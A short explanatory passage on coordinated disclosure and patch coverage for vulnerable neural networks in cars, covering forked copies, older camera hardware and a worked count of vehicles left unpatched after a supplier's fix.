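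The developer of a shared network might not be legally responsible for fixing copies of it in other systems. Baidu supplies Apollo "as is", and Regulation 155 doesn't require it to update a university's Autoware vehicle. A carmaker that used the copied network in an approved car would have to monitor and manage the risk. An assessor should therefore notify Baidu, Autoware's maintainers and known operators separately, then check the weights on each vehicle.

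Older hardware can miss a fix even without a fork. Newer Mobileye cameras may correctly read altered signs like McAfee's, but that didn't help owners of 2016 Teslas with EyeQ3, so a database entry marked "fixed in newer versions" would be of little use to them.

Suppose a vulnerable module is in 100,000 cars. A remote update reaches 60,000 of them, and 95% install it, which leaves 3,000 vulnerable. Another 30,000 need a workshop visit, but only half get one, which leaves 15,000. The last 10,000 have chips that can't run the new network. In total, 28,000 cars remain vulnerable after the supplier announces its fix.

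For those 10,000 cars, the carmaker can restrict the affected function, replace the module or warn the owners. The assessor should keep the report open until the carmaker has chosen one and can show which cars it has reached.
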